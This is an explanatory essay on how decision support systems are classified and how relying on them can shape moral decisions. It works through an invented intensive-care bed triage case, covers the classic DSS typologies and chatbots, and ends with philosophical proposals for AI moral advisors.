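# Types of Decision Support Systems and How Relying on Them Can Distort Ethical Decisions

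## Decision support, ethical decisions and reliance

A decision support system (DSS) is a computer system that provides information, analysis or recommendations for a decision that a person formally still makes. Examples include a hospital program that estimates a patient's chance of survival and a chatbot that someone asks whether to report a colleague. The idea comes from business planning. *Decision Systems Redux* (Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019) traces the term to a 1971 article by the management researchers Gorry and Scott Morton, who wanted a name for systems that help with decisions no fixed procedure can fully settle. A few years earlier, Scott Morton had studied marketing and production managers as they used a screen and a light pen to plan the output of laundry equipment.

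Such decisions often raise moral questions. Doctors consult software about who should get a scarce treatment, and soldiers about whether to strike a target. In *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans’ ethical decision-making*, Poszler and Lange (2024) reviewed 45 publications on how these systems affect the people who use them and found conflicting claims. Some scholars hold that the systems help people notice what matters and act on their own values. Others hold that users adopt values from outside and lose practice at moral judgement. A few of these claims are supported by measurements, but many are arguments about what is likely to happen.

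### Between information and automation

Power and colleagues use the term "decision automation" for software that applies rules to specified inputs and picks one of several predefined outcomes for a recurring task. A bank's program does this when it approves or refuses a loan with no employee involved. If a loan officer sees the same credit score and makes the choice, the program is providing decision support, even if the software is unchanged. A system can also combine the two, for example by handling 95% of cases alone and passing the remaining, harder cases to people.

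A screen that displays a patient's potassium level only provides information. A program that flags a low potassium level because the doctor has just prescribed digoxin, a heart drug that low potassium makes more dangerous, is decision support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses examples like these in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which excludes software that only displays or prints medical information. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report on military systems, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, defines decision support more broadly and includes tools that aid a decision by displaying relevant information. The important word is probably "relevant", because when a system selects or orders information for a particular decision, its designers have already judged what bears on that decision.

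The word "formally" in the definition also matters. According to the ICRC, decision support systems influence decisions directly and often significantly, though they do not "make" them. A person who approves every output without reading it still formally makes the decision. The FDA therefore regulates decision support software as a medical device when its purpose is to replace or direct a professional's judgement instead of informing it.

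### The last bed, and four steps to a decision

An intensive-care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it: a 76-year-old man with severe pneumonia and a 45-year-old woman with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Neither can wait, and no other hospital can take them. The team consults a tool that estimates each patient's chance of survival from their age, diagnoses and test results. The tool gives no recommendation, and the doctor in charge decides.

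The case is invented, but hospitals have had to prepare for similar ones. In *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020) found public guidelines in 26 states on who should get a ventilator in a shortage, and 24 of them recommended some scoring system.

In ethical decision-making, a person notices a moral issue (awareness), judges what is right (reasoning), resolves to do it (intent) and acts (behaviour). These four steps go back to a 1986 model by the psychologist James Rest. Poszler and Lange class the model among the rationalist theories, which treat moral choice as conscious reasoning. A decision support system can affect any of the four steps.

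Awareness means that someone on the team sees the bed as a moral question as well as a logistical one. Poszler and Lange report a study by Ebrahimi and Hassanein in which users of a data analytics tool recognised a moral issue more readily when the tool displayed demographic details of the people behind the data. A bare ranking of case numbers might well have the opposite effect. In the reasoning step, the doctor picks out the morally relevant facts, weighs them and draws on principles. The survival tool supplies one of these facts. Other systems set out the options with arguments for and against, or ask users to justify a choice.

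Intent is the resolve to put moral considerations ahead of others, such as the wish to avoid a scene with the family of the patient who is not chosen. Ebrahimi and Hassanein found that moral motivation rose when the tool brought users closer to the people affected, for example by showing pictures. De Cremer and Narayanan argue that systems can also weaken moral motivation, because people who see a machine as in charge may disengage morally. Finally, behaviour is carrying out the decision. A system can advise on how to do that, or it can make one action easier than another, for instance by filling in the higher-scoring patient's name on the admission form.

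Rest's order puts reasoning before judgement. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt challenged that order in 2001, arguing that a quick intuition usually produces the verdict and that reasoning often follows, largely to justify it. If he is even partly right, it matters a good deal when the doctor sees the tool's estimate. A doctor who has met the woman's children in the corridor may already lean towards her, and will then look for support in the estimate. Poszler and Lange cite a similar argument by Liu and colleagues, that users act more readily on a recommendation that fits their own moral intuitions. If the doctor reads the estimate before meeting either patient, the number may shape the intuition itself. Reasoning still has a role on Haidt's account, and the designers of systems that question their users are betting that asking for reasons can change a first impression.

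### What "survival" leaves open

The tool returns a percentage for each patient. Somebody had to decide what that percentage measures, even though it looks like a plain medical fact. The two patients might compare as follows, using invented but plausible figures.

| What the tool estimates | Man, 76 | Woman, 45 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving hospital alive, with the bed | 70% | 55% | Man |
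| Chance of being alive at one year, with the bed | 45% | 50% | Woman |
| Expected further years of life, with the bed | about 3 | 15 | Woman |
| What the bed adds to the chance of leaving hospital alive | 30 points (from 40%) | 45 points (from 10%) | Woman |

The life-years row assumes that people still alive at one year live on average another 7 years at his age and 30 at hers, so the calculations are 0.45 × 7 and 0.50 × 30. The rows are equally accurate but measure different things, and only one favors the man.

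Hospital records show a gap between survival to discharge from intensive care and survival at one year. In *One-year survival after admission in the intensive care unit*, Sepulveda and Ramírez-Santana followed 218 patients, of whom 73.9% survived the unit and 57.8% were alive after a year. The gap can be wider in old age. *One-Year Outcomes After ICU Discharge in Patients Aged 80 Years and Older* reports that of 131 patients who left intensive care alive, 63 (48.1%) were still living a year later. A tool that measures survival only to discharge would count the other 68 as successes.

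The last row of the table changes the baseline but keeps the endpoint. If the man gets the bed, the expected number of the two who leave hospital alive is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80. If the woman gets it, the number is 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95. A team that wants to save as many lives as possible would therefore choose wrongly if it gave the bed to the patient with the higher percentage. Actual protocols differ in which measure they use. *Decision Model for Allocation of Intensive Care Unit Beds* describes an influenza protocol by Christian and colleagues that gives the highest priority to eligible patients with the greatest probability of survival. The *Israeli Position Paper* on triage during the COVID-19 pandemic instead compares each patient's expected outcomes with and without intensive care.

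Whether life-years should count at all is a long-standing moral dispute. *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* sets out four relevant principles. One is to maximise life-years, and another, "fair innings", favours the young so that they can reach the later stages of life. A "life projects" principle favours young to middle-aged people who are still raising children or building careers, and an egalitarian principle requires treating everyone equally. The first three favour the woman, while an egalitarian might toss a coin. The common phrase "maximising benefits" does not settle the dispute either. *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, on the rationing of machines that oxygenate blood outside the body, reports an influential set of recommendations that uses the phrase to mean both saving more lives and saving more years of life.

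These choices change how patients are ranked. Piscitello and colleagues describe a patient with moderate organ failure and a separate condition likely to cause death within a year. The patient had intermediate priority for a ventilator under Pennsylvania's guideline but high priority in neighbouring New York, because the two states disagreed about whether a life-limiting condition should count.

In *Simulation of the mortality after different ex ante (secondary) and ex post triage*, repeatedly selecting patients by survival probability lowered deaths in the unit, both overall and within each group of patients, but people with disabilities and pre-existing illness were refused or discharged disproportionately often. This would happen even if the estimates were perfectly accurate. A team that consults a survival tool is also already leaning towards allocating beds by expected benefit. *Public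 attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* lists lotteries and priority for the worst-off among the alternatives, and a survival estimate is of no use in a lottery.

### Reliance, and what it might distort

Reliance means letting a system's output affect one's decision, whether or not one claims to trust it. Trust is the attitude of expecting the output to be good enough to depend on. Obedience means following a system's directions because one believes it has the authority to give them. A doctor can tell her colleagues that she distrusts a tool that predicts survival and still give a bed to one patient over another because the tool scored that patient higher, which is reliance without trust. If the hospital orders its staff to follow the tool's ranking, she may obey it even though she thinks it is foolish.

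People can rely on a decision support system to different degrees, and some reliance is the purpose of having one. American law recognises this. According to the FDA, software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets health professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not "rely primarily" on it. The agency does not think software for urgent decisions meets this condition, because there is too little time for the review. Reliance becomes over-reliance when people follow advice more than its quality or their own examination of it warrants. This can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it.

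Reliance might distort the doctor's judgement about which patient should have the bed, her deliberation (weighing the reasons on each side before she concludes), or her responsibility for the outcome. Poszler and Lange take from the literature an account on which people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it and know the alternatives and what to expect from them. A doctor who has no idea how the tool arrived at 70% has less of that knowledge. These effects can occur separately. She might skip the weighing and choose the patient she would have chosen anyway. Or she might weigh everything carefully, change her mind for good reasons, and carry her full share of responsibility for the result.

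Calling any such change a distortion requires a standard to compare it with. The choice the doctor would have made alone is a poor standard, because unaided people get tired, overlook morally relevant facts and make errors of logic. Much of the case for building the systems is the hope that they will correct these failings.

A better standard is the doctor's own considered values, meaning those she would hold after reflection. The philosopher John Rawls described this reflection as adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose she believes, on reflection, that a bed should go where it does the most good. She sees 70% and 55%, thinks the figures show where that is, and admits the man. Relying on the tool has led her to a wrong decision by her own values. However, those values may themselves be bad. Volkman and Gabriels, quoted by Poszler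 and Lange, point out that people who start from the wrong values and apply them more carefully just become "more consistently wrong".

An independent moral standard avoids that problem because what is right does not depend on what the doctor believes. One version appeals to an ideal observer, an imagined judge who has all the relevant information and no stake in the outcome. But someone then has to work out what the ideal observer would choose, and the table shows how hard that is. A person who wants to maximise life-years and a person who wants to draw lots disagree about whether the doctor should have looked at the tool at all. The standard works best when hardly anyone disputes the answer, but people seldom seek advice in those cases.

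The remaining candidate is a sound procedure, which depends on whether the doctor knew what the percentage measured, considered the reasons on both sides, and could explain her choice to the family of the patient she turned away. Triage guidelines rely heavily on this idea. Piscitello and colleagues found that 15 of the 26 states recommended a committee separate from the treating doctors, partly for objectivity, and the *Israeli Position Paper* recommends structured decisions for transparency and consistency. The weakness is that two careful teams can follow the same procedure and admit different patients, and they cannot both have made the best choice unless the two choices were equally good.

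The same decision can count as distorted by one standard and not by another. Suppose the doctor leans towards giving the woman the bed, then reads the two percentages and gives it to the man without asking what they measure. Her procedure was bad. But if she believes on reflection that the patient more likely to leave hospital alive should come first, and she favoured the woman only out of sympathy for someone her own age, the tool brought her back to her own values. An experiment can show that advice changed people's decisions by comparing those who received it with those who did not. To judge whether the advice distorted those decisions, researchers also need to choose one of these standards and collect the data it requires, such as a record of what the participants valued beforehand.

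## Classifications of decision support systems in general

A doctor deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed could be given a survival estimate, a list of triage guidelines, or a recommendation to admit a particular patient. These leave very different amounts of the decision to the doctor. Researchers have sorted decision support systems into types since about 1970. Most of them wanted to help companies choose which software to build, and gave little thought to how it might influence users' moral decisions. Their classifications are still useful for studying that influence, because each is based on a different question about the systems, and the answer often indicates where in a decision a system could sway its user.

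In *Decisive and Incisive*, Sharkey, Acton and Conboy (2008) compared the older classification schemes and found two kinds. Linear schemes rank systems by what they can do. Mason's 1969 scale, for example, runs from a "databank", which stores everything of interest, to a "decision-taking" system, which starts the action itself. Grids sort systems by the organisation and the decision they serve. Sharkey and colleagues think linear schemes are more popular because they are easier to explain, but they also see this simplicity as the schemes' flaw.

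### How structured the decision is

The best-known grid for classifying decision support systems comes from *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971). Companies had spent fifteen years bringing in computers, but Gorry and Scott Morton saw little effect on how managers made decisions. They blamed the lack of a framework for thinking about what the systems were for. Their framework classifies decisions first, and systems only by the decisions they support. Their working paper uses the name "Management Decision Systems" for what the published article called decision support systems.

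One side of Gorry and Scott Morton's grid comes from Robert Anthony's work on planning and control. Strategic planning sets an organisation's objectives and the policies for reaching them, management control ensures that people use resources effectively, and operational control ensures that specific tasks get done. The other side comes from Herbert Simon, who divided problem solving into three phases: noticing the need for a decision (intelligence), developing possible courses of action (design) and selecting one (choice). A decision is structured if someone can write down a procedure for all three phases, semi-structured if one or two phases lack a procedure, and unstructured if all three do. They filled the grid with business examples and warned that its boundaries are fuzzy.

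| | Largely structured | Largely unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Processing orders, restocking parts | Scheduling jobs on machines |
| Management control | Analysing budget variances, short-term forecasting | Preparing a budget |
| Strategic planning | Mix of tankers in an oil fleet, factory location | Mergers, new products |

Restocking is a structured decision because a formula can determine how much to order without anyone exercising judgement, provided everyone agrees that the aim is the lowest cost. If a company uses *D* parts a year, pays *K* for each order and pays *h* to store one part for a year, the order size that minimises total ordering and storage costs is √(2*DK*/*h*). For a company that uses 1,000 parts a year and pays $20 per order and $4 to store a part for a year, the formula gives an order size of 100 parts.

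In the intensive-care case, the first two phases are easy because the need for a decision and the options are both clear. Only the choice lacks a procedure, so the decision is semi-structured, and it belongs to operational control because it concerns a specific task. But the choice lacks a procedure because people disagree about what the bed is for, and questions about objectives belong to strategic planning. Gorry and Scott Morton expected relatively little ambiguity about goals in structured operational work. A developer who picks survival to discharge as the tool's measure is in effect setting hospital policy, but the tool presents that policy to the doctor as a fact about a patient. The grid classifies the policy decision and the bedside decision separately, so it cannot show that a bedside tool contains a policy decision.

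Gorry and Scott Morton also thought that the line between structured and unstructured decisions moves over time. Restocking, for example, had once required a highly skilled, well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula could do it better for standard items, on average, than most people. They did not expect managers to run out of work, since there were ten more problems to solve for every one solved.

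In moral decisions, the line can move in two ways, and I think the difference between them matters more than anything else in the framework.

A decision can become structured because people come to understand the problem better, as they did with restocking, or because someone fixes a criterion and builds a procedure around it while the disagreement continues. If a hospital orders its staff to admit whoever has the higher percentage, the decision is structured by the next morning, but the hospital has learned nothing about who should get the bed. Both changes count as the same progress on the grid.

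Whether a problem is structured may depend as much on the person deciding as on the problem. Ginzberg and Stohr, in *Decision Support Systems*, report Moore and Chang's objection that a problem has structure only relative to a particular decision maker. A doctor who is certain that the bed should go to whoever gains most from it has to do little more than compare 45 points with 30. For a colleague who favours a lottery, those figures are irrelevant, and a system built around them structures a different problem from hers.

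*An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework* describes a laboratory study with MBA students that tested part of the framework. The results firmly supported the assumption that different types of system call for different levels of information attributes. How well the students told those attributes apart also depended on the presentation and on their "field dependency", meaning how strongly a detail's surroundings affect the way someone perceives it. The study provides evidence about information needs, but not about whether people would agree on which moral decisions are structured.

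### What the system gives its user

Steven Alter studied the first wave of these systems as a doctoral student at MIT, and Alter (1976), in *Computer aided decision making in organizations*, set out a typology that he developed further in a book of 1980. As Power (2008), in *What is Alter's DSS taxonomy?*, explains, its dividing question is how far a system's output can directly determine the decision. There are seven types, and a hospital might own one of each:

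- File drawer systems retrieve items of data, such as yesterday's blood results.
- Data analysis systems let users work on data, for instance to plot a month's admissions by age.
- Analysis information systems bring together several sources of data and some small models, perhaps to compare bed occupancy with staffing.
- Accounting models calculate consequences from fixed definitions, such as the cost of opening two more beds.
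- Representational models estimate consequences that depend on how the world behaves, such as a patient's chance of survival.
- Optimization models find the best solution under stated constraints, such as the nursing rota with the least overtime.
- Suggestion models produce a specific recommendation, such as which patient to admit.

The survival tool is a representational model, two steps short of a suggestion model. Alter's order is helpful because it shows that someone must still decide who gets the bed after seeing the estimate. But more direct systems may not have more influence on moral decisions, though the order can seem to imply that they do. A doctor who reads "admit the woman" can see that it is a recommendation and ask for the reasons, but she may not think to ask what a percentage measures, because it does not look like a recommendation. Even a file drawer system can sway her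 if it shows a patient's age at the top of the screen and leaves out the names of his grandchildren.

Sharkey and colleagues report Doke's complaint that Alter's categories are too broad because they include expert systems and even some ordinary reporting systems. They also cite a textbook by Turban in which a version of Alter's list ends with "making decisions", and they remark that a system that can make decisions has a more central role than support.

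*From DSSs to Cooperative Systems* summarises Hättenschwiler's scheme, which has only three categories, based on the system's relationship with its user. A passive system aids the decision without producing explicit suggestions, while an active system produces them. A cooperative system lets the decision maker modify its suggestions, then repeats the process until a satisfying solution emerges.

The survival tool is classed as passive, but the term is misleading because two percentages from such a system can be enough to reverse the doctor's decision. The term "cooperative" is misleading in the opposite direction. It suggests that users keep control, and they often do, because they can correct a suggestion that overlooks something. But the process ends when the user is satisfied, so the term covers both users who improve a bad suggestion and users who revise a good one until it matches what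 they wanted all along.

Daniel Power thought that decision support had outgrown Alter's seven types. Power (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Makers*, merged them into three and added two more, and Power (2004), in *Specifying an Expanded Framework for Classifying and Describing Decision Support Systems*, restated the result. The dividing question is which technical component dominates, or "drives", the system:

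- Data-driven systems give access to large collections of structured data, especially a company's own records over time.
- Model-driven systems let users work with a financial, statistical or optimization model, usually without needing a large database.
- Knowledge-driven systems hold specialised expertise, often as rules, and can recommend actions.
- Document-driven systems find and manage unstructured material such as policies, minutes and web pages. A search engine is the typical tool.
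- Communications-driven systems help several people decide together, through video links, shared whiteboards or email.

The survival tool is model-driven, but a developer could have built it differently. A data-driven version might show what happened to the last 200 similar patients, and a knowledge-driven version might apply rules from experienced intensive-care doctors. All three could produce the same 70% estimate, but the doctor could question each in a different way. She could check how similar the 200 patients were in the data-driven version, read the rules and disagree with them in the knowledge-driven version, or change an input in the model-driven version and see how the estimate changes. The dominant component can therefore matter to her deliberation, but it has no bearing on whether survival to discharge was the right thing to estimate.

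Sources also define these labels differently. Power reserves recommendations mainly for knowledge-driven systems, while *From DSSs to Cooperative Systems* describes model-driven systems as the ones that suggest actions. A person therefore can't rely on the label to tell whether a system recommends anything and would need to check directly.

Power adds three secondary dimensions: the intended users, the purpose and the technology for delivering the system. The intended users deserve more attention than they get. Most systems serve people inside the organisation that owns them, but Power notes that a company can also offer customers a model-driven system to help them choose a product. The company then has a stake in the customer's choice. No other early scheme comes as close to classifying systems by whose interests they serve.

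### How much of the work the computer does

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the remote control of underwater vehicles, including their mechanical arms and sensors, and examines how human control changes with the degree of automation. Its scale of automation levels became a standard way to describe how work is divided between a human and a computer.

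Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, describe a scale of automation with ten levels. At level 1 the person works without help from the computer. The computer offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 the computer also acts, but only if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

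Levels 2 to 5 fit the definition of decision support fairly well. Level 6 is harder to classify. The person can still stop the action, so the decision is formally hers, but the system treats her silence as agreement. A doctor who is busy with another patient when the time runs out is counted as approving the action without having considered it.

A single number also hides differences between functions, so Parasuraman and colleagues separate four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The survival tool does nearly all the analysis, but it leaves the decision to the doctor and plays no part in carrying it out. The four-part profile shows that most of the work behind the doctor's judgement is automated, even though the tool would rate level 2 at most on the ten-level scale and so seem harmless.

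JUDGE, a 1960s military program described by Power and colleagues, has almost the opposite profile to the hospital system. It dispatched aircraft on close air support missions, which are attacks near friendly troops, and did better than a conventional dispatching system in the reported evaluations. Experts explicitly judged the value of each target as it appeared, and the program used those judgements to work out how many aircraft to send. In the hospital, the program supplies the estimate and the doctor allocates. Rating both systems only by their overall level of automation could make them look much alike. But anyone worried about moral influence would want to examine the experts' target values in JUDGE and the choice of survival measure in the hospital system.

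Intermediate levels of automation were intended partly to keep people engaged. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) contrasts them with the older practice of assigning each task wholly to a person or a machine, and presents them as a way to keep operators involved and aware of the situation. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described the alternative, automation that creates jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

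Levels of automation still do not describe the values built into a tool. Two survival tools can have identical profiles even though one estimates survival to discharge and the other survival at one year. In the intensive-care example, the first favours the man and the second favours the woman. This difference comes entirely from the choice of outcome, which the levels do not record.

### What the design permits and encourages

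*Designing Management Support Systems Using an Integrative Perspective* (1997) draws on three concepts from the information systems researcher Mark Silver: restrictiveness, guidance and customizability. System restrictiveness is how much, and in what way, a system limits the ways its users can make a decision. Decisional guidance is how the system's design steers users among the ways that remain. Customizability is how much users can change the system to suit themselves.

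The survival tool is restrictive. It lets the doctor compare patients by their chance of survival with the bed, but not by how much the bed would improve that chance or by expected years of life, and it doesn't let her choose between them by lottery. She can still do all of these on paper, so the tool restricts her only while she uses nothing else, though a tired doctor at three in the morning may well do that.

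Silver classifies guidance as suggestive or informative, and as deliberate or inadvertent. Suggestive guidance recommends what to do, while informative guidance offers relevant information without a recommendation. Guidance is inadvertent when, for example, developers list patients by percentage, highest first, simply because a list needs some order. They do not intend to recommend anyone, but the order may still steer users toward the patient at the top. Inadvertent guidance is more awkward ethically because nobody chose it, so nobody may be ready to defend it.

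Restriction and guidance can partly replace each other, since designers have little left to guide when a system permits only one procedure and more opportunities to steer users when it permits many. Restriction is not always bad. A hospital could program the tool to withhold its percentages until the doctor has typed in her own reasons for and against each patient, which limits how she can decide but might protect her judgement. Process-oriented systems, which help users reason through an ethical decision without aiming at a fixed answer, depend on such restrictions.

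Meredith and Arnott argue that every decision support system imposes a structure on its user's thinking. To represent a decision at all, a developer has to settle what counts as an option, which consequences appear and what form they take. For example, a screen that shows two patients and a percentage for each presents the allocation of a hospital bed as a contest between individuals and leaves out the possibility that the hospital should have opened another bed last month.

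Gorry and Scott Morton would probably have accepted much of this. They thought one important role of the systems was "educative", because managers would gain insight from models of their environment. As a safeguard, the manager would help build the model, and an analyst would draw out assumptions the manager already used but had never put into words. The model's structure would then be largely the manager's own. This safeguard works less well when a hospital buys a finished tool, because the doctor has usually had no part in building it.

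Meredith and Arnott's argument also proves less than it may seem to, because a paper form imposes a structure too, and so does a colleague who asks, "What are his chances?" If everything that helps with a decision structures it, structure alone cannot be an objection to decision support systems. Decision aids differ in how easily users can notice the structure and whether they can depart from it, and experiments would need to test both.

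The table below places the survival tool under each scheme.

| Dividing question | Where the survival tool falls | What this shows about moral influence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| How structured is the decision, and at what level of management? | Semi-structured, operational control | The final choice has no agreed procedure | The developer's measure acts as hospital policy |
| How directly can the output determine the decision? | Representational model | A step of judgement remains after the estimate | An estimate can sway people without recommending anything |
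| What is the system's relationship with its user? | Passive | The tool makes no explicit suggestion | A passive tool can reverse a decision |
| Which component dominates? | Model-driven | Where the doctor could look for errors | Whether the model estimates the right thing |
| How much does the computer do, on one scale? | Level 2 at most | The doctor selects and acts | The computer does most of the analysis |
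| How much of each function does it do? | Analysis high, selection low, action none; acquisition depends on whether staff enter the data | Influence enters mainly through the analysis | Which values shaped the analysis |
| What does the design restrict and steer? | Restrictive about the measure, with no explicit recommendation | Which comparisons are missing from the screen | Whether the doctor notices, or minds |

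### AI-powered systems and the chatbot problem

Most of these schemes predate systems that learn from data or hold a conversation. Pedrazzoli, D'Asaro and Badino (2023), in *How do Decision Support Systems Nudge?*, consider them too old-fashioned for such systems and propose dividing decision support into traditional and AI-powered systems. Traditional systems use straightforward techniques that let users follow how they produce their output. AI-powered systems, which other researchers call intelligent decision support systems, include recommendation and forecasting systems, image recognition and chatbots. They usually rely on machine learning and are harder to interpret. Pedrazzoli and colleagues avoid the word "intelligent" because they see the main differences as transparency and complexity.

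The classification further divides AI-powered systems into two types. "Strong" systems use AI to produce their output, while "dynamic-interface" systems also use it in the interface, as a chatbot does. Users of a dynamic-interface system may therefore have trouble understanding both how it reached its advice and why it presented the advice that way.

The survival tool would be traditional if it added up points for age and organ failure, and AI-powered if it were a neural network trained on hospital records. Pedrazzoli and colleagues concede that the boundary is unclear because the concept of AI is ambiguous. Both kinds of system can also be easy or hard to understand. A short decision tree learned from data may be easy to read, while a spreadsheet that six people have extended over ten years may be too complicated for anyone to follow. If the worry is that users cannot follow the reasoning,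 it would be better to sort systems by how easy they are to understand. Even a transparent score can contain a contestable value judgement, because seeing exactly how much being 76 counts against the man does not tell the doctor whether his age should count at all.

The more original part of their paper concerns nudging. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how choices are arranged that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or greatly altering the economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts healthy food next to the till. According to Pedrazzoli and colleagues, a traditional system can nudge by graphically highlighting the options that fit the user's goals. An AI-powered system can also adapt to what it has recorded about a user, or present itself in a way meant to raise or lower the user's confidence in its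 output. A conversational system can nudge through language, including how it words its questions, much as the wording of a survey affects the answers.

This paper is conceptual and does not measure how strong these effects are. It says that researchers still need to investigate whether visual nudges work when turned into dialogue. It also treats nudging by traditional systems as little more than good design, which seems too relaxed. Highlighting the survival tool's higher percentage in green would serve the user's goals only if her goal is survival to discharge. Silver's term "inadvertent guidance" covers cases like this better than "nudge" does, because the definition of digital nudging quoted in the paper requires an intention to influence.

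A chatbot built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, is hard to place in any of these schemes because it might change category several times in ten minutes. Suppose the doctor consults one about the same bed. She asks for the hospital's triage policy, and the chatbot acts as a document-driven, passive system. She pastes in the test results and asks how each patient is likely to do, which makes it something like a representational model, though perhaps a poor one. Then she asks whom to admit. If it answers, it becomes an active system and a suggestion model at level 4. When she objects that it left out the man's better odds and it revises its answer, it becomes a cooperative system. If the hospital has connected it to the admissions software, it could complete the form and wait for her approval, which is level 5.

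Power's question about the dominant component has no good answer for the chatbot. It recommends actions, as knowledge-driven systems do, but it need not contain the explicit rules that Power had in mind. It runs on a statistical model, but the doctor cannot adjust that model the way a planner changes a cost in a spreadsheet. Power lists chat tools under communications-driven systems, but he was thinking of people chatting with one another. His 2001 framework allows for hybrids. *Remaining Issues*, a slide on the website he edited, lists among the open questions how to find the dominant component of a system with many, and whether every system is a hybrid, in which case the label would not distinguish the chatbot from other systems.

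Gorry and Scott Morton's grid works better because it classifies the decision. Allocating the bed remains a semi-structured problem whatever the doctor consults. The grid also helps identify a newer danger, that users may mistake a semi-structured problem for a structured one. Gorry and Scott Morton had no reason to consider this in 1971, when a system that printed an order quantity could do little else and its users knew the problem was structured. A chatbot can answer "How many parts should I order?" and "Who should get the bed?" in the same fluent paragraph, so users can't tell from the format that the first answer follows from an agreed aim and the second depends on a disputed one.

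Restrictiveness and guidance probably give the most useful description. The chatbot is far less restrictive than the survival tool, since the doctor can ask it about life-years, lotteries or the family in the corridor. It can also guide the doctor in many more ways, through which consideration it puts first, whether it says the man "loses" the bed or the woman "receives" it, and what it asks the doctor next. The survival tool influences the decision at one fixed point, which a critic can find, while a chatbot may influence it at many points that can differ between conversations.

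Because a chatbot can inform a professional's judgement in one sentence and direct it in the next, it makes more sense to classify each exchange than the chatbot as a whole. Regulators such as the FDA face the same difficulty in classifying chatbots. If a study records only that doctors "used a chatbot", readers cannot tell whether the doctors looked up a policy or asked for a verdict. Researchers would need to record what the doctors asked, what form the answer took and which values the answer assumed.

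## Classifications of systems that support ethical decisions

The general classifications of decision support do not sort systems by whose values they apply, but this is a central question for philosophers who write about moral advice from machines. Their classifications grew out of a debate about moral enhancement, which means making people morally better by improving their motives, their understanding of what is right or how often they act on it. The debate used to focus on drugs and other biomedical methods, but by 2015 some participants had turned to software, which people can decline to use and which does not alter their biology.

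### Four proposals for a moral advisor

In 2015, Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a program that gives moral advice based on the user's own values. As Lara and Deckers (2019) describe it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, the user picks values from a broad list that the program supplies and ranks them by importance. The program then recommends the decision that fits the ranking.

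Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) developed the idea in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They start by noting that people often fall short of their own standards for mundane reasons. For example, someone who cares about the environment may not know what an empty cup is made of or which bin leads to a recycling plant. A restaurant app already takes in information about a city, models it by the user's criteria, searches, and returns a result. Giubilini and Savulescu would add moral criteria, such as how the restaurant's suppliers treat their animals.

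Their advisor resembles the ideal observer described by the philosopher Roderick Firth in being disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, it gives only conditional verdicts of the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this." Users who have never worked out any principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would derive rules from the answers and store them for later.

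Klincewicz, writing in 2016, had less faith in users' values. According to Poszler and Lange, he thought that a system that takes its criteria from users also takes in their biases, so he wanted an advisor with built-in moral principles that could answer "Should I report this to the authorities?" with a definite yes or no. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes his proposal as an "artificial moral reasoning engine" that openly presents arguments from established theories, including utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much good they do overall, and Kantianism, which judges them by duty. Users could then change their behaviour for reasons they had seen and accepted. But Klincewicz also thought that people hold on to their deepest values when they hear counterarguments, and it is not obvious why the engine's arguments would be more persuasive.

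Lara and Deckers did not want anyone's values fixed in advance. Their "Socratic" assistant takes its name from Socrates, whom Plato compared to a midwife because he helped others give birth to their own knowledge. The user always gives the first answer to a moral problem and always makes the final decision. In between, the assistant examines the answer. It would have six functions:

- checking the user's factual claims against scientific evidence
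- pointing out unclear concepts, such as "death" or "person"
- exposing fallacies and contradictions
- comparing the answer with the main positions in ethics, and warning the user if it is far from common sense or the law
- monitoring the user for problems such as hunger and exhaustion, and the surroundings for heat and noise
- advising on how to carry out the decision

In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) defends the same approach. He argues that the technology would do better than human instruction only if it made people better able to decide reflectively for themselves, instead of directly influencing their behaviour.

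Parts of the Socratic assistant already existed as teaching software. Lara and Deckers describe a program about Dax Cowart, an accident victim with severe burns who insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother, and the program periodically asked them whether his request to be allowed to die should be accepted. Other researchers had built programs around a single theory, such as JEREMY, which applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism.

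### Who decides, and by whose values

Lara and Deckers distinguish exhaustive, auxiliary and Socratic enhancement. In exhaustive enhancement, the machine decides and people obey, either because a brain implant directs their actions or because a political system punishes them for deviating. This is not decision support, since no person makes the decision. In auxiliary enhancement, the machine gives advice based on the user's values, as Savulescu and his co-authors proposed. In Socratic enhancement, the user reasons in dialogue with the machine.

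Lara and Deckers raise five objections to exhaustive enhancement. First, people disagree about which ethical theory the machine should follow. Second, designers make errors and hardware fails. Third, a machine that fixes today's morality in place prevents moral progress, as a nineteenth-century machine might have prevented progress on slavery. Fourth, people who merely obey the machine stop exercising moral judgement. Fifth, they argue that computers cannot make moral judgements because they lack emotional sensitivity.

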